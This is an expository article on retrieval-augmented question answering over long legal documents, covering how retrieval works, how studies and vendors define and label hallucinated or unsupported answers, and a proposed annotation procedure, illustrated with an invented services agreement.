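# Retrieval-augmented question answering over long legal documents and its effect on fabricated and unsupported answers

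## How a system answers questions from passages of a long legal document

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model, a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. The system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question, then gives the question and passages to the model, which writes an answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and compared the method with closed-book answering, in which the model has only what it learned in training. Sellers of legal research software have since adopted the method, and engineers also use it to answer questions about a single long contract, statute or judgment.

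Lawyers have a particular reason to want a system that answers from retrieved passages. In 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a Manhattan federal judge penalised two lawyers whose brief relied on cases that ChatGPT had invented (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such incidents and had identified 2,334 of them by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

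The total in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, typically fake citations, plus a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. It excludes fake citations that no judge wrote about. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 decisions in late December 2025, so it has roughly tripled in a year. But the quarterly figures for 2026 have fallen, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and told Robert that he does not think the total is large. Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, but Hicks notes that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

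### The services agreement

An invented services agreement is 60,000 tokens long, or about 45,000 words. (A token is the unit of text a model processes, about three-quarters of an English word.) Clause 14.2 caps the supplier's liability at twelve months' fees, "subject to clause 14.5". Clause 14.5, about 700 tokens later, lifts the cap for data breaches. A customer whose records have leaked asks whether the agreement caps the supplier's liability for a data breach.

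A reader who saw only clause 14.2 and missed the four words that refer elsewhere would wrongly answer yes, and could quote the contract in support. Legal documents are full of such cross-references. Singh, Tripathi and Singh (2026), in *StrucChunk*, give "subject to Section 167" as a typical example and argue that a reader cannot interpret the provision without the text it refers to.

### From document to answer

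The system first splits the services agreement into passages, which engineers call chunks. Splitting was hard to avoid with early models, which could take in little text at once. *Legal Question-Answering in the Indian Context* (Nigam, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) used a GPT-3 model that could take in only about 4,000 tokens, including the instructions and question. Newer models can take in the whole agreement at once, but a library of statutes and judgments can still be too large. The paper's collection of Indian criminal law contained about 61.6 million tokens.

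Designers differ over where to split documents into passages. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each, with no overlap. Nigam and colleagues aimed for passages of 1,000 characters and repeated 250 characters from one passage to the next. Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026), in *CanLegalRAGBench*, tried maximum lengths from 1,024 to 8,192 characters on Canadian judgments, with an overlap of 128, and had the software split the text at line ends, full stops and spaces. Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, first split a manual of criminal law from the Australian state of Victoria by chapter and subchapter, then divided any part that was still too long into passages of at most 512 tokens.

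Neighbouring passages share some text so that a sentence cut off in one may still appear whole in the other. *LLMs for LLMs* (2025), a paper on long legal documents, recommends overlap for this reason. At 512 tokens a passage, the services agreement yields about 120 passages, or more with overlap, and clauses 14.2 and 14.5 fall in different ones.

Next, an embedding model converts each passage into an embedding: a list of numbers, always of the same length, that represents the text. The lists had 768 numbers in the system of Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, and 1,536 in one of the two models that Nigam and colleagues tried. No single number means anything a person could read off. What matters is that texts with similar meaning get lists that lie close together, and the model has to learn this. Karpukhin and colleagues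 trained theirs on questions $q$, each with one passage $p^+$ that answers it and several passages $p^-$ that do not, by minimising

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)} + \sum_{p^-} e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^-)}}$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the similarity of two embeddings. The loss shrinks as the answering passage pulls ahead of the others. In their best version the wrong passages included one that shared many words with the question and did not contain the answer, so that the model had to learn more than word-matching.

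A vector store, a database built for embeddings, then holds the results. All of this happens once, before anyone asks a question, and is cheap. Nigam and colleagues paid about 25 dollars to embed their whole collection.

When the customer's question arrives, the system embeds that too. Nigam and colleagues stress that the question must go through the same embedding model as the passages, since lists from unrelated models are not comparable. (Karpukhin and colleagues did use two models, one for questions and one for passages, but trained them as a pair.) The system then compares the question's embedding $q$ with each passage's embedding $p$, commonly by cosine similarity:

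$$\cos(q,p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert} = \frac{\sum_i q_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of each list's length, so only direction affects the score. If embeddings had two numbers and the question's were (3, 4), a passage on liability at (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, and a passage on invoicing at (4, −3) would score 0. Karpukhin and colleagues used only the top of the fraction, which gives the same ranking when every embedding has length one.

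A passage with a high cosine similarity to the question resembles it but may not answer it. For example, a definition of "Data Breach" on page 3 of the agreement might well resemble the customer's question more closely than clause 14.5, which contains the answer.

The system keeps the $k$ passages with the highest scores. Nigam and colleagues kept four. Four passages of 512 tokens would cover about a thirtieth of the services agreement. The system puts the selected passages into the prompt (the text that the model receives) with the question and an instruction. In the strict form of the design, the instruction is to answer only from the passages and to state when they are not enough to answer the question.

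Actual instructions can be looser than that. Nigam and colleagues told GPT-3 to use the context in the document, and added that "it is acceptable to say Sorry, I don't know". They also told it, "You have knowledge of all laws and legal judgments of India". Such a prompt allows the model to answer from its training, and the user cannot easily tell which parts of the answer came from there.

The original design of 2020 differed from the current one in a way that matters for the services agreement. In one of their two versions, Lewis and colleagues had the model read the question $x$ together with one passage $z$ at a time, and then combined the probabilities of each possible answer $y$:

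$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $p(z \mid x)$ is the weight the retriever gives the passage. Clauses 14.2 and 14.5 are in separate passages, so this method would never have given them to the model together. Systems that put all $k$ passages into one prompt avoid this problem, and the model then has to infer how the passages relate to one another.

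### Searching by keyword instead

Ranking by embeddings goes by the name of dense retrieval. The older alternative is keyword retrieval, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question. Its standard formula is BM25, given here in the form that *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) sets beside cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,p) = \sum_{t \in q} \mathrm{IDF}(t) \cdot \frac{f(t,p)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,p) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|p|}{\text{average length}}\right)}$$

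The sum runs over the words $t$ of the question, and $f(t,p)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the passage. The constant $k_1$ limits how much repeating a word raises the score, and $b$ sets how much the formula lowers the scores of long passages. $\mathrm{IDF}(t)$ gives rare words more weight. With $N$ passages, $n$ of which contain the word, it is usually $\ln\left(\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}+1\right)$. In a services agreement of 120 passages, a word found in half of them, as "supplier" might be, gets a weight of 0.69, while a word found in three gets 3.54.

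Keyword retrieval misses paraphrases. If clause 14.2 says that liability "shall not exceed" a sum, the customer's word "cap" won't match it. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, which a passage about the "villain" Sauron answers. Dense retrieval can match such paraphrases, but it is weaker on exact strings such as section numbers, citations, and defined terms, which lawyers constantly search for. Singh and colleagues therefore combine keyword and dense rankings, a practice known as hybrid retrieval.

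Whether dense retrieval or BM25 does better seems to depend a good deal on who wrote the question. On questions from real Google searches, Karpukhin and colleagues found an answer-bearing passage among the top 20 for 78.4% of questions with dense retrieval and 59.1% with BM25. On the SQuAD question set, BM25 did better, at 68.8% to 63.2%. They suspect this is partly because the people who wrote the SQuAD questions had the passage in front of them and borrowed its words. A lawyer with the contract open is in much the same position, unlike a client who has never read it. On Canadian case law, with questions that imitate both lawyers and lay people, Zhao and colleagues found that dense retrieval did much better than BM25, which did so poorly that the hybrid also did worse than dense retrieval alone.

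### The argument for retrieval

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) explain the appeal of retrieval by comparing it to taking an open-book exam instead of a closed-book one. Asked for the year of an obscure case, a model with no documents may give a plausible but wrong year. A model given the court record can copy the year from it. Vendors made much stronger claims. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters claimed that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero".

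For a conclusion that strong, the argument needs at least four premises:

1. Splitting the document leaves the text that settles the question in a usable state.
2. The retriever finds that text and ranks it among the top $k$.
3. If the text is missing from the retrieved passages, the model refuses, meaning that it declines to answer or reports that the passages do not settle the question.
4. If the text is there, the model reads it correctly and adds nothing.

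Grant all four and every response is either a correct answer with the document behind it or a refusal. (A question about the law at large also requires a collection that is complete and up to date. For the services agreement, somebody only has to load the right file.)

The example shows how demanding each premise is. Even if splitting leaves clause 14.5 intact, its passage alone does not state the limit if the clause reads "the limit in clause 14.2 shall not apply to a Data Breach". The retriever has to return the exception as well as the rule, although a passage that sets out a cap on liability may seem to answer the customer's question in full. Once both clauses are in the prompt, the model must let the exception override the rule without adding a replacement cap. Many real agreements set a higher cap for data breaches instead of removing the cap, and a model trained on many of them could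 supply a figure that this agreement does not contain.

Most depends on the premise that a model will refuse to answer when the passages it receives are insufficient. If models always did this, bad splitting and bad retrieval would cause some unhelpful responses but no false ones. But when a model receives clause 14.2 without clause 14.5, clause 14.2 alone can still suggest a plausible answer. To refuse, the model must identify the words "subject to clause 14.5", detect that clause 14.5 is not among the passages, and treat its absence as a reason not to answer.

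Lewis and colleagues counted it as an advantage that their retrieval-augmented system could answer correctly even when no retrieved passage contained the answer, which it did for 11.8% of such questions on one test. This ability is useful for general knowledge, but when the question is about a private contract that the model never saw in training, an answer that isn't in the retrieved passages is a guess.

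When a system gets the customer's question wrong, it can be hard to tell which premise failed. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) found at least one unsupported or contradicted claim in 8% to 48% of answers, depending on the system and the body of law. They point out that an error may start in retrieval, in the writing of the answer, or in the interaction of the two. Butler and Butler first check whether the retrieved passages support the answer. If they do not, the error is a hallucination. If they do and the answer is still wrong, it is a retrieval error when the passage that experts marked as containing the answer is missing, and a reasoning error when that passage is present. Suppose the model saw only clause 14.2 and told the customer that the cap applies. If clause 14.5 were the marked passage, Butler and Butler would record a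 retrieval error, even though splitting the document had separated the two clauses and the model had failed to refuse.

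## What makes an answer correct, supported or fabricated

Whether an answer is true and whether a source backs it are separate questions. In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the claimant's lawyers argued that the council had failed to consider relevant evidence, and they cited a case called *Ibrahim*, which did not exist. According to Local Government Lawyer, the High Court judge, Ritchie, found the submission "wholly logical, reasonable and fair in law".

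A real source can also support a false answer. In the services agreement, for example, clause 14.2 supports a false answer for a customer who misses clause 14.5. Researchers and vendors disagree about which of these failures count as hallucinations, so a hallucination rate means little without a definition of the term.

### Three texts that might back an answer

For the services agreement, "backed by a source" can mean backed by the retrieved passages, by the whole agreement, or by the governing law. Suppose the retriever returns the passage with clause 14.2 but misses the one with clause 14.5. The retrieved passages then support the answer "liability is capped", but the whole agreement contradicts it. If a statute forbade suppliers to limit their liability for leaked records, a customer could recover more than the cap even if the agreement had no clause 14.5.

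Researchers choose what to check an answer against based on what they are testing. Butler and Butler call an answer grounded if the retrieved passages support it, even if those passages are irrelevant to the question. This tests whether the model kept to the passages it was given. Magesh and colleagues say a model can be unfaithful to its training data, its prompt or the facts of the world. They check answers against the facts of the world because they are testing tools that lawyers use to find out what the law is.

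In a footnote they add that a study of contract analysis would do better to compare answers with the prompt. This is sensible if the prompt contains the whole contract. But if it contains only four of 120 passages, a model that reads clause 14.2 and reports a cap has arguably been faithful to its prompt, and the customer still has the wrong answer. So for a question about a single contract, an annotator needs to compare the answer with the whole contract to judge whether it is true, and with the retrieved passages to judge whether the model made something up.

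### The Stanford labels

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, label each response in two steps. The first label is for correctness:

- A response is correct if it is accurate and relevant to the question.
- It is incorrect if it contains any false statement, even one that has no bearing on the question.
- It is a refusal if the model declines to answer or gives an irrelevant answer.

This standard is strict about false statements and lenient about omissions. Annotators counted partly correct responses as correct, so a response that said only that clause 14.2 sets a general cap "subject to clause 14.5" would probably pass, even though it would not answer the customer's question.

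Correct responses then get a second label, for groundedness. The paper's example is the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "Yes", citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, is grounded, because that case established the right. "Yes", citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, is misgrounded, because *Miranda* is about the rights of suspects in police custody. "Yes" with no citation is ungrounded. Under the annotators' instructions, every relevant and non-trivial legal proposition needed a source. If one proposition had no source and another had a wrong one, the whole response counted as misgrounded, the more serious of the two labels.

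The two labels combine into three outcomes. A response is accurate if it is correct and grounded, hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded, and incomplete if it is a refusal or ungrounded. An ungrounded response counts as incomplete because it asserts nothing false but leaves out the authorities that a lawyer needs. A misgrounded response counts as hallucinated because it makes a false statement about what a source supports.

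"Grounded" here has a legal sense that differs from the usual one in computer science. Computer scientists generally call an answer grounded if it sticks to the documents the model received, even if those documents are unsuitable. Magesh and colleagues require support in the law that governs the question. If the retriever returns a case from the wrong jurisdiction and the model cites it for a correct statement, they label the response misgrounded, even though Butler and Butler would call it grounded. Magesh and colleagues chose the legal sense because they were judging the retriever and the model as one product.

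One of their examples shows how much the two senses can differ. Before the main test, they asked Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis's research tool, about the standard of review in abortion cases. It gave the "undue burden" standard and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned. *Reynolds* does describe that standard, but the answer was wrong because the standard comes from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022.

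The scheme gives incorrect responses no groundedness label, which is a drawback for studying fabrication. The annotators' instructions included a "fabricated" label for citing a source that does not exist, but it too applied only to correct responses. So readers cannot tell from the labels alone whether a false answer misreads a real case or invents one.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer can be right in nine statements and wrong in the tenth. Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024), in *RefChecker*, therefore split each answer into claims and compare every claim with a reference text. They write a claim as a triplet of subject, relation and object, for example (liability for a data breach, is capped at, twelve months' fees). Each claim gets one of three labels:

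- Entailed: a reader can infer the claim directly from the reference text.
- Contradicted: the reference text conflicts with the claim.
- Neutral: the reference text is not enough to settle the claim either way.

When a system retrieves documents, Hu and colleagues use the retrieved text as the reference. Researchers still use this three-way test, for instance in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026).

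The neutral label is awkward because a neutral claim may be true. In *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), a legal expert labelled 838 claims from answers about the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, and Luxembourg's civil code. The expert marked 579 as entailed, 228 as neutral and 31 as contradicted. The hallucination rate is 31% if both neutral and contradicted claims count, and 3.7% if only contradicted claims do. A second expert might have separated neutral from entailed claims differently, but would have had to relabel a great many to close that gap.

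Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, add a second comparison, with a reference answer known to be correct and complete. They call a claim correct if the reference answer entails it and incorrect otherwise, and then check whether any retrieved passage entails it too. This gives separate names to failures that the Stanford labels merge:

- A correct claim that no retrieved passage supports is "self-knowledge", because the model must have supplied it from training.
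- An incorrect claim that a retrieved passage does support is "noise sensitivity".
- An incorrect claim that no retrieved passage supports is "hallucination".

If a model reads clause 14.2, misses the exception and tells a customer that the cap applies, "noise" is the right category for the error. The word is odd, though, because clause 14.2 is the general rule on liability, which any lawyer would want to see.

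"Incorrect" is a less apt label, because it includes true statements that the reference answer leaves out. When Das and colleagues applied these measures to GPT-5 with keyword retrieval on the GDPR, about half of its claims were labelled incorrect, and nearly all of those had support in a relevant passage. They take such results to mean that models misinterpret or over-generalise what they read. That is probably true of some of the claims, but the answers averaged about 18 claims each, and many of the rest may be accurate details that a shorter reference answer did not mention.

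The definitions also affect how to read the range of 8% to 48% of answers with an unsupported or contradicted claim, reported in the companion paper, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* Das and colleagues define a wide rate, which counts neutral and contradicted claims, and a strict rate, which counts only contradicted ones, so the strict rate should never be higher. Yet for GPT-5 with keyword retrieval on the civil code, the wide rate is 1.2% of claims and the strict rate is 6.1%. The wide rates match the figures for "hallucination" in their benchmark paper, which uses the word as Ru and colleagues do. If the wide rates measure hallucination in that sense, the range of 8% to 48% leaves out every false claim that a retrieved passage supports, including the mistake of relying on clause 14.2 to report a cap.

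### What vendors have meant by hallucination

Mike Dahn, head of product management for Thomson Reuters' research service, Westlaw, said that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero." LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) printed the remark along with his explanation that invented cases and statutes rarely appeared when retrieval was used. In this sense, a tool hallucinates only when it invents a source, not when it makes a false statement about a real case.

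LexisNexis made a similarly narrow promise. Wellen wrote for the company in *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations* that "our promise is not perfection", but that all linked citations were free of hallucination. Her colleague Jeffrey Pfeifer told LawNext that "linked" means the user can follow a hyperlink to review the source. He also said that the Stanford researchers had taken "a wider position" on what a hallucination is.

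Magesh and colleagues object that a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would satisfy the LexisNexis promise. Lexis+ AI came close to this when they asked it about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It gave a real citation for *Luther v. Locke*, a case that another judge had decided.

Vendors have not used a single definition of hallucination. In 2023, another Thomson Reuters executive, quoted by Magesh and colleagues, described hallucinations as responses that "sound plausible but are completely false". In *No Surprises*, Wellen (2025) included invented facts as well as invented cases and citations. LexisNexis has also reworded its promise. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* found that the company had changed "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" in the title of Wellen's earlier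 post. The LexisNexis (2024) version calls the linked citations "verified and reliable".

Dahn came to think the word "hallucination" unhelpful. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) recommends talking about "errors" instead, because people often use "hallucination" only for fabrication, and customers may care just as much about a real case that is wrong for the question. The Stanford researchers agree with him on this point. Limiting the word to fabrication does have a practical advantage, because software can look up whether a case exists, but somebody has to read the case to find out whether it supports the answer.

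### Six answers to the customer's question

The table labels six possible answers about the cap on liability for a data breach. For the Stanford scheme, we treat the agreement as the governing text. The claim checks cover only what each answer says about the cap, not its citation. In the column for clause 14.2 alone, we assume that the retriever missed clause 14.5 and that the checker, usually another language model, reads clause 14.2 as a flat cap.

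| Answer | Stanford scheme | Claim check against the whole agreement | Claim check against clause 14.2 alone | Hallucination if only invented sources count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No cap applies", citing clause 14.5 | Correct, grounded: accurate | Entailed | Contradicted | No |
| "No cap applies", citing clause 14.2 | Correct, misgrounded: hallucinated | Entailed | Contradicted | No |
| "No cap applies", with no citation | Correct, ungrounded: incomplete | Entailed | Contradicted | No |
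| "Capped at twelve months' fees", citing clause 14.2 | Incorrect: hallucinated | Contradicted | Entailed | No |
| "Capped at 5 million", with no citation | Incorrect: hallucinated | Contradicted | Neutral | No, but yes if invented facts count |
| "The passages do not settle this" | Refusal: incomplete | No claim about the cap | No claim about the cap | No |

The answer "capped at twelve months' fees" rests on a real clause, which the model received and cited accurately. An annotator who saw only the retrieved passage could well mark it as supported and mark the true answer, "no cap applies", as contradicted. An annotator who used the whole agreement as the reference would reverse both labels. A more careful checker would notice the words "subject to clause 14.5" in the passage and mark both answers as neutral, since the passage leaves the question open. But the model missed those words,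 and a checker built on a similar model may well miss them too.

The Stanford scheme gives the same label to "capped at twelve months' fees", which is a misreading, and "capped at 5 million", an invented figure that did not come from the agreement. The two errors would need different fixes, and retrieving clause 14.5 might well correct the misreading. Ru and colleagues would call the misreading noise sensitivity and the invented figure hallucination.

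The label for the answer "no cap applies", which cites clause 14.2, is debatable. Under the Stanford instructions, a citation is good enough if the cited document itself cites the right authority, and clause 14.2 does refer to clause 14.5. That standard seems too generous here, since a customer who looked up clause 14.2 would find a cap and might conclude that the answer was wrong.

The claim checks give "no cap applies" the same result whichever clause it cites, even if it cites none. An answer without a citation can therefore still be supported. If clause 14.5 was among the retrieved passages, the model may have read it correctly but not cited it, whereas if the clause was not retrieved, the model guessed.

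### Whether a true but unsupported answer has failed

Butler and Butler count an answer without a citation as a hallucination. They argue that a lawyer can always disprove a false conclusion if it is verifiable, but can never prove an unverifiable one true. This goes too far for a contract, because the customer's lawyer can find the clause in the document even if the answer doesn't mention it. But they are right that the reader can't tell from the answer alone whether it is true. Without a citation, "no cap applies" and "capped at 5 million" look equally trustworthy.

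Courts also expect lawyers to show where a proposition comes from. The Supreme Court of Queensland (2024) tells them to identify the particular passages they rely on in a judgment. Hearsay, an Australian legal journal, explains that a judge must verify that each case stands for the proposition, unless the proposition is uncontroversial.

*Ayinde* adds little support to this side of the argument. The solicitors in that case called their five fictitious citations "cosmetic errors". New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reported that the judge was scathing about that description and ordered that the legal team be referred to their regulators, although he could not find that AI was to blame. His ruling is good evidence that a sound argument does not excuse an invented source. It is much weaker evidence about an answer with no source, which gives the court no false information.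 Magesh and colleagues draw the same distinction when they call misgrounded answers hallucinated and ungrounded ones merely incomplete.

However, lawyers do not cite authority for everything. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Practice Direction* (2012) excludes from the bundle for an appeal any authorities for propositions that nobody disputes. Magesh and colleagues included 20 questions about well-established rules, such as the four factors that decide fair use in copyright, and note that such background knowledge does not always require a citation to a specific case. It would be harsh to fail a system for stating those factors correctly without a citation.

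Dahn even argues that a wrong reference does little harm if the answer is right, because the researcher, who already has the correct answer, will read the cited case, see that it does not fit, and look for a better one. Magesh and colleagues, however, consider such errors potentially more dangerous than an invented case because they are harder to spot. The disagreement is mostly about whether lawyers check. Dahn, whose company sells the tool, assumes that they do, and says that every answer would need checking even if only 1% contained errors. If he is right, an answer without any citation is a poor product even when it is true, because the lawyer has to start the search from scratch.

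There is a stronger case for counting a correct but unsupported answer as a failure when the question is about a private contract rather than the law at large, because the model cannot have learned the contract's terms in training. If the system answers "no cap applies" without retrieving clause 14.5, it might give the same answer about an agreement that has no such clause. Testers should count that answer as a failure, but separately from "capped at 5 million", because a customer who acted on "no cap applies" would have been right.

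## How to label unsupported, ambiguous and refused answers

To keep a lucky guess apart from an invented figure, an annotator has to record several judgments about an answer before giving it a label. For the services agreement, the procedure could run like this:

1. Split the answer into claims and set aside any that need no source.
2. Judge whether each claim is true of the whole agreement, and separately whether the retrieved passages support it.
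3. Write down which text each judgment rests on.
4. Mark how much each false or unsupported claim matters.
5. Derive one label for the whole answer, by a rule fixed in advance.

The overall label comes last because nobody can recover the detailed labels from it. When Magesh and colleagues judged correctness, their annotators used separate labels for partly correct answers, irrelevant answers and stock refusals. The researchers merged these into "correct" and "refusal" only in the final analysis. Anyone who thinks partly correct answers should not count as correct could use the original labels to separate them again.

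### Splitting the answer into claims

In *ANAH*, Ji, Gu and colleagues (2024) labelled about 12,000 sentences from answers to general-knowledge questions, one sentence at a time. They used the label "No Fact" for sentences such as "I hope my reply is helpful". Sentences are easy to identify, but a single legal sentence can contain a rule, an exception and a deadline. Citations cause a similar problem when a model states two propositions and puts one source after both. Magesh and colleagues accept this only if the source supports both propositions, so their annotators still had to separate them.

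Some claims are not worth checking. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) proposes checking only "consequential" claims, meaning those whose truth could plausibly change what the user does, the risk they see or whether they go to a lawyer. An explanation of liability caps would not count unless the answer based advice on it. The annotation guide in *HalluDetect* (2025), a study of legal chatbots, allows "I recommend seeking a lawyer" without a source. But it requires annotators to flag any phone number, email address or postal address that is missing from the chatbot's documents, even if it is correct. That seems sensible, since users will act on these details and the chatbot must have produced them without a source.

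Suppose the retriever returns clause 14.2 without clause 14.5, and the system answers: "Clause 14.2 caps the supplier's liability at twelve months' fees. The cap covers data breaches. You must notify the supplier within 30 days." The agreement sets no time limit for notice. The annotator's record would look like this:

| Claim | True of the whole agreement? | Supported by the retrieved passages? | Severity |
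|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 14.2 caps liability at twelve months' fees | Yes, as the general rule | Yes | None |
| The cap covers data breaches | No, because of clause 14.5 | In part, since clause 14.2 is "subject to clause 14.5" | Major |
| The customer must give notice within 30 days | No | No | Major |

The answer as a whole is incorrect. The record also shows that the second claim was wrong because a clause was missing, and that the model made up the third.

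### What the annotator has to read

An annotator who sees only the retrieved passages will call a claim unsupported even if a clause elsewhere in the document supports it. *PublicHearingBR* (Fernandes, Dobins and colleagues, 2024) has this limitation. It covers 206 hearings of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, with transcripts averaging about 18,000 words, from which ChatGPT extracted 4,238 opinions. The researchers split each speaker's remarks into overlapping five-sentence passages and retrieved the four closest to each opinion. A consultant from the Chamber read only those four and could not infer 504 of the opinions (11.89%) from them. The researchers called this an upper bound on the hallucination rate, because text outside the four passages might support some of the 504.

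Reading too little of a contract can also hide errors, since clause 14.2 alone seems to support the false answer. So the rate of claims unsupported by the retrieved passages may be an upper bound on claims with no support anywhere, but not on false claims.

Ji and colleagues reduced the false alarms by adding a second check against a longer passage. GPT-4 first compared each English sentence with a 400-token window from the reference document. If it could not verify the sentence, it tried again with a 2,400-token window, and human annotators judged the sentences it still could not verify. In the services agreement, a 2,400-token window starting at clause 14.2 would easily include clause 14.5. But GPT-4 used the longer window only for sentences that had failed the first check. "The cap covers data breaches" might well pass the first check, and then only a human reviewer could catch the error.

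For a single contract, the annotator should therefore read the whole agreement before labelling anything. For each claim, they should reread the cited clause, every clause it refers to and the definitions of its terms, and search for clauses that override it. Ideally, a different person would judge whether each claim is supported, because someone who knows about clause 14.5 will find it hard to read clause 14.2 as the model received it.

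Labeling answers this way is slow. Zhao and colleagues expected experts to spend less time checking the documents their systems retrieved than researching and writing the model answers. But the experts took two to three hours to research and write answers for a batch of eight questions, and over an hour per question to check the documents.

### Degrees of support

Between full support and none there are several cases that call for different corrections. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose seven labels, which the services agreement can illustrate:

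| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct support | "The general cap is twelve months' fees", citing clause 14.2 |
| Support by inference | "No cap applies to your leaked records", citing clause 14.5 and the definition of "Data Breach" |
| Partial support | "The cap covers data breaches", citing clause 14.2 |
| Contradiction | "The cap covers data breaches", citing clause 14.5 |
| No address | "You must give notice within 30 days", citing clause 14.2 |
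| Out of scope | Any claim that cites an earlier version of the agreement, since replaced |
| Unsettled | "The cap covers fines", if the agreement can be read either way |

Their example of partial support is close to the customer's problem. Someone who lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A real rule gives 30 days for ordinary civil appeals, but the next subparagraph gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. An answer of "yes" that cites the 30-day rule would pass a check that the source exists and is on topic.

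Taranukhin and Shwartz tried their labels on 18 answers they had written themselves and found partial support common. They had designed the questions to bring out partial support, so the result is not an estimate of how often real systems give partly supported answers. *HalluHard* (2026) has no middle category in its instructions for checking legal citations, so a description that the source only partly supports counts as not grounded. It is safer to record partial support separately and merge it with other labels later if necessary.

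A claim labelled "unsupported" is not necessarily made up. From each of two set-ups, Zhao and colleagues sampled 25 claims that their software had marked as unsupported. About 42% of the claims from one set-up were valid context or conclusions, and around 60% from the other were reasonable syntheses of several texts, worded too differently from the originals for the software to match them.

### Small errors and serious ones

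Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, separate small errors from serious ones. They gave three models 100 everyday legal problems, set in turn in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The models had no documents to consult. Each had to name a law that applied, down to the subsection, and summarise it. Two lawyers looked up the provisions and labelled the 900 responses:

- Accurate: the summary is right in all essential respects.
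- Minor hallucination: it is right in most essential respects.
- Major hallucination: it is neither.
- No Law: the model said that no written law applied.

The minor label covers a reference that is slightly off, such as section 5(a)(i) for section 5(a)(ii). It also covers extra detail that is not in the provision but is probably right and does not change the substance. In one minor hallucination, a model correctly said that a Californian landlord must return a deposit within 21 days, but cited subsection (g)(1) instead of (h)(1). In a major one, another model was asked about a defendant who flees before the final court date and cited a section on challenging the loss of parole. Of all responses, 54% contained a hallucination and 36% contained a major one, so a third of the responses with hallucinations had only minor ones.

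Other guides are stricter. For questions that asked for a citation, where the details are the whole answer, Magesh and colleagues marked a citation as incorrect if the year was off by one. *HalluDetect* tells annotators to ignore how large an inconsistency is.

When an answer cites the wrong contract clause, the size of the numbering error matters less than which clause the reader finds. Citing clause 14.4 instead of 14.5 is a minor error if 14.5 comes next on the page. Citing 14.2 also gets only one digit wrong, but it leads the customer to a clause that seems to mean the opposite.

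Counting the faulty claims is another way to measure severity. Das and colleagues found that most answers with any unsupported claims had just one, although one answer from GPT-5 had nine. But nine unsupported remarks about background could be harmless, while a single unsupported claim that the cap applies could persuade a customer to settle for far too little. Taranukhin and Shwartz would weight each claim by risk. On high-risk questions, they would give no credit for the choice of response if the response states an unsupported deadline or eligibility rule as settled law.

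### Four kinds of ambiguity

The label "ambiguous" is more useful if the annotator also records whether the ambiguity is in the question, the document, the answer or the annotator's own understanding, because it is tempting to apply the label to any answer that is hard to judge.

A customer who asks "Is liability capped?" may mean liability in general or liability for a data breach. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. A grader can't judge such an answer from the exchange alone, so whoever writes the test questions should list the reasonable readings before seeing any answers. An answer passes if it asks which reading the customer means, or if it states one and is correct under it. For example, "In general yes, but not for data breaches" passes.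 "Yes, at twelve months' fees" counts as ambiguous because it is true under only one reading and doesn't say which.

The document may leave a question open. Suppose the drafter had left "data breach" undefined, and the supplier emailed the customer's records to another client, who deleted them unread. Lawyers could argue about whether clause 14.5 applies. The correct answer is then "the contract does not settle this", preferably with a citation of clause 14.5 and both readings. A flat yes or no is incorrect because it presents one reading as what the contract provides. Before accepting "does not settle this", the annotator has to check that no other clause resolves the point.

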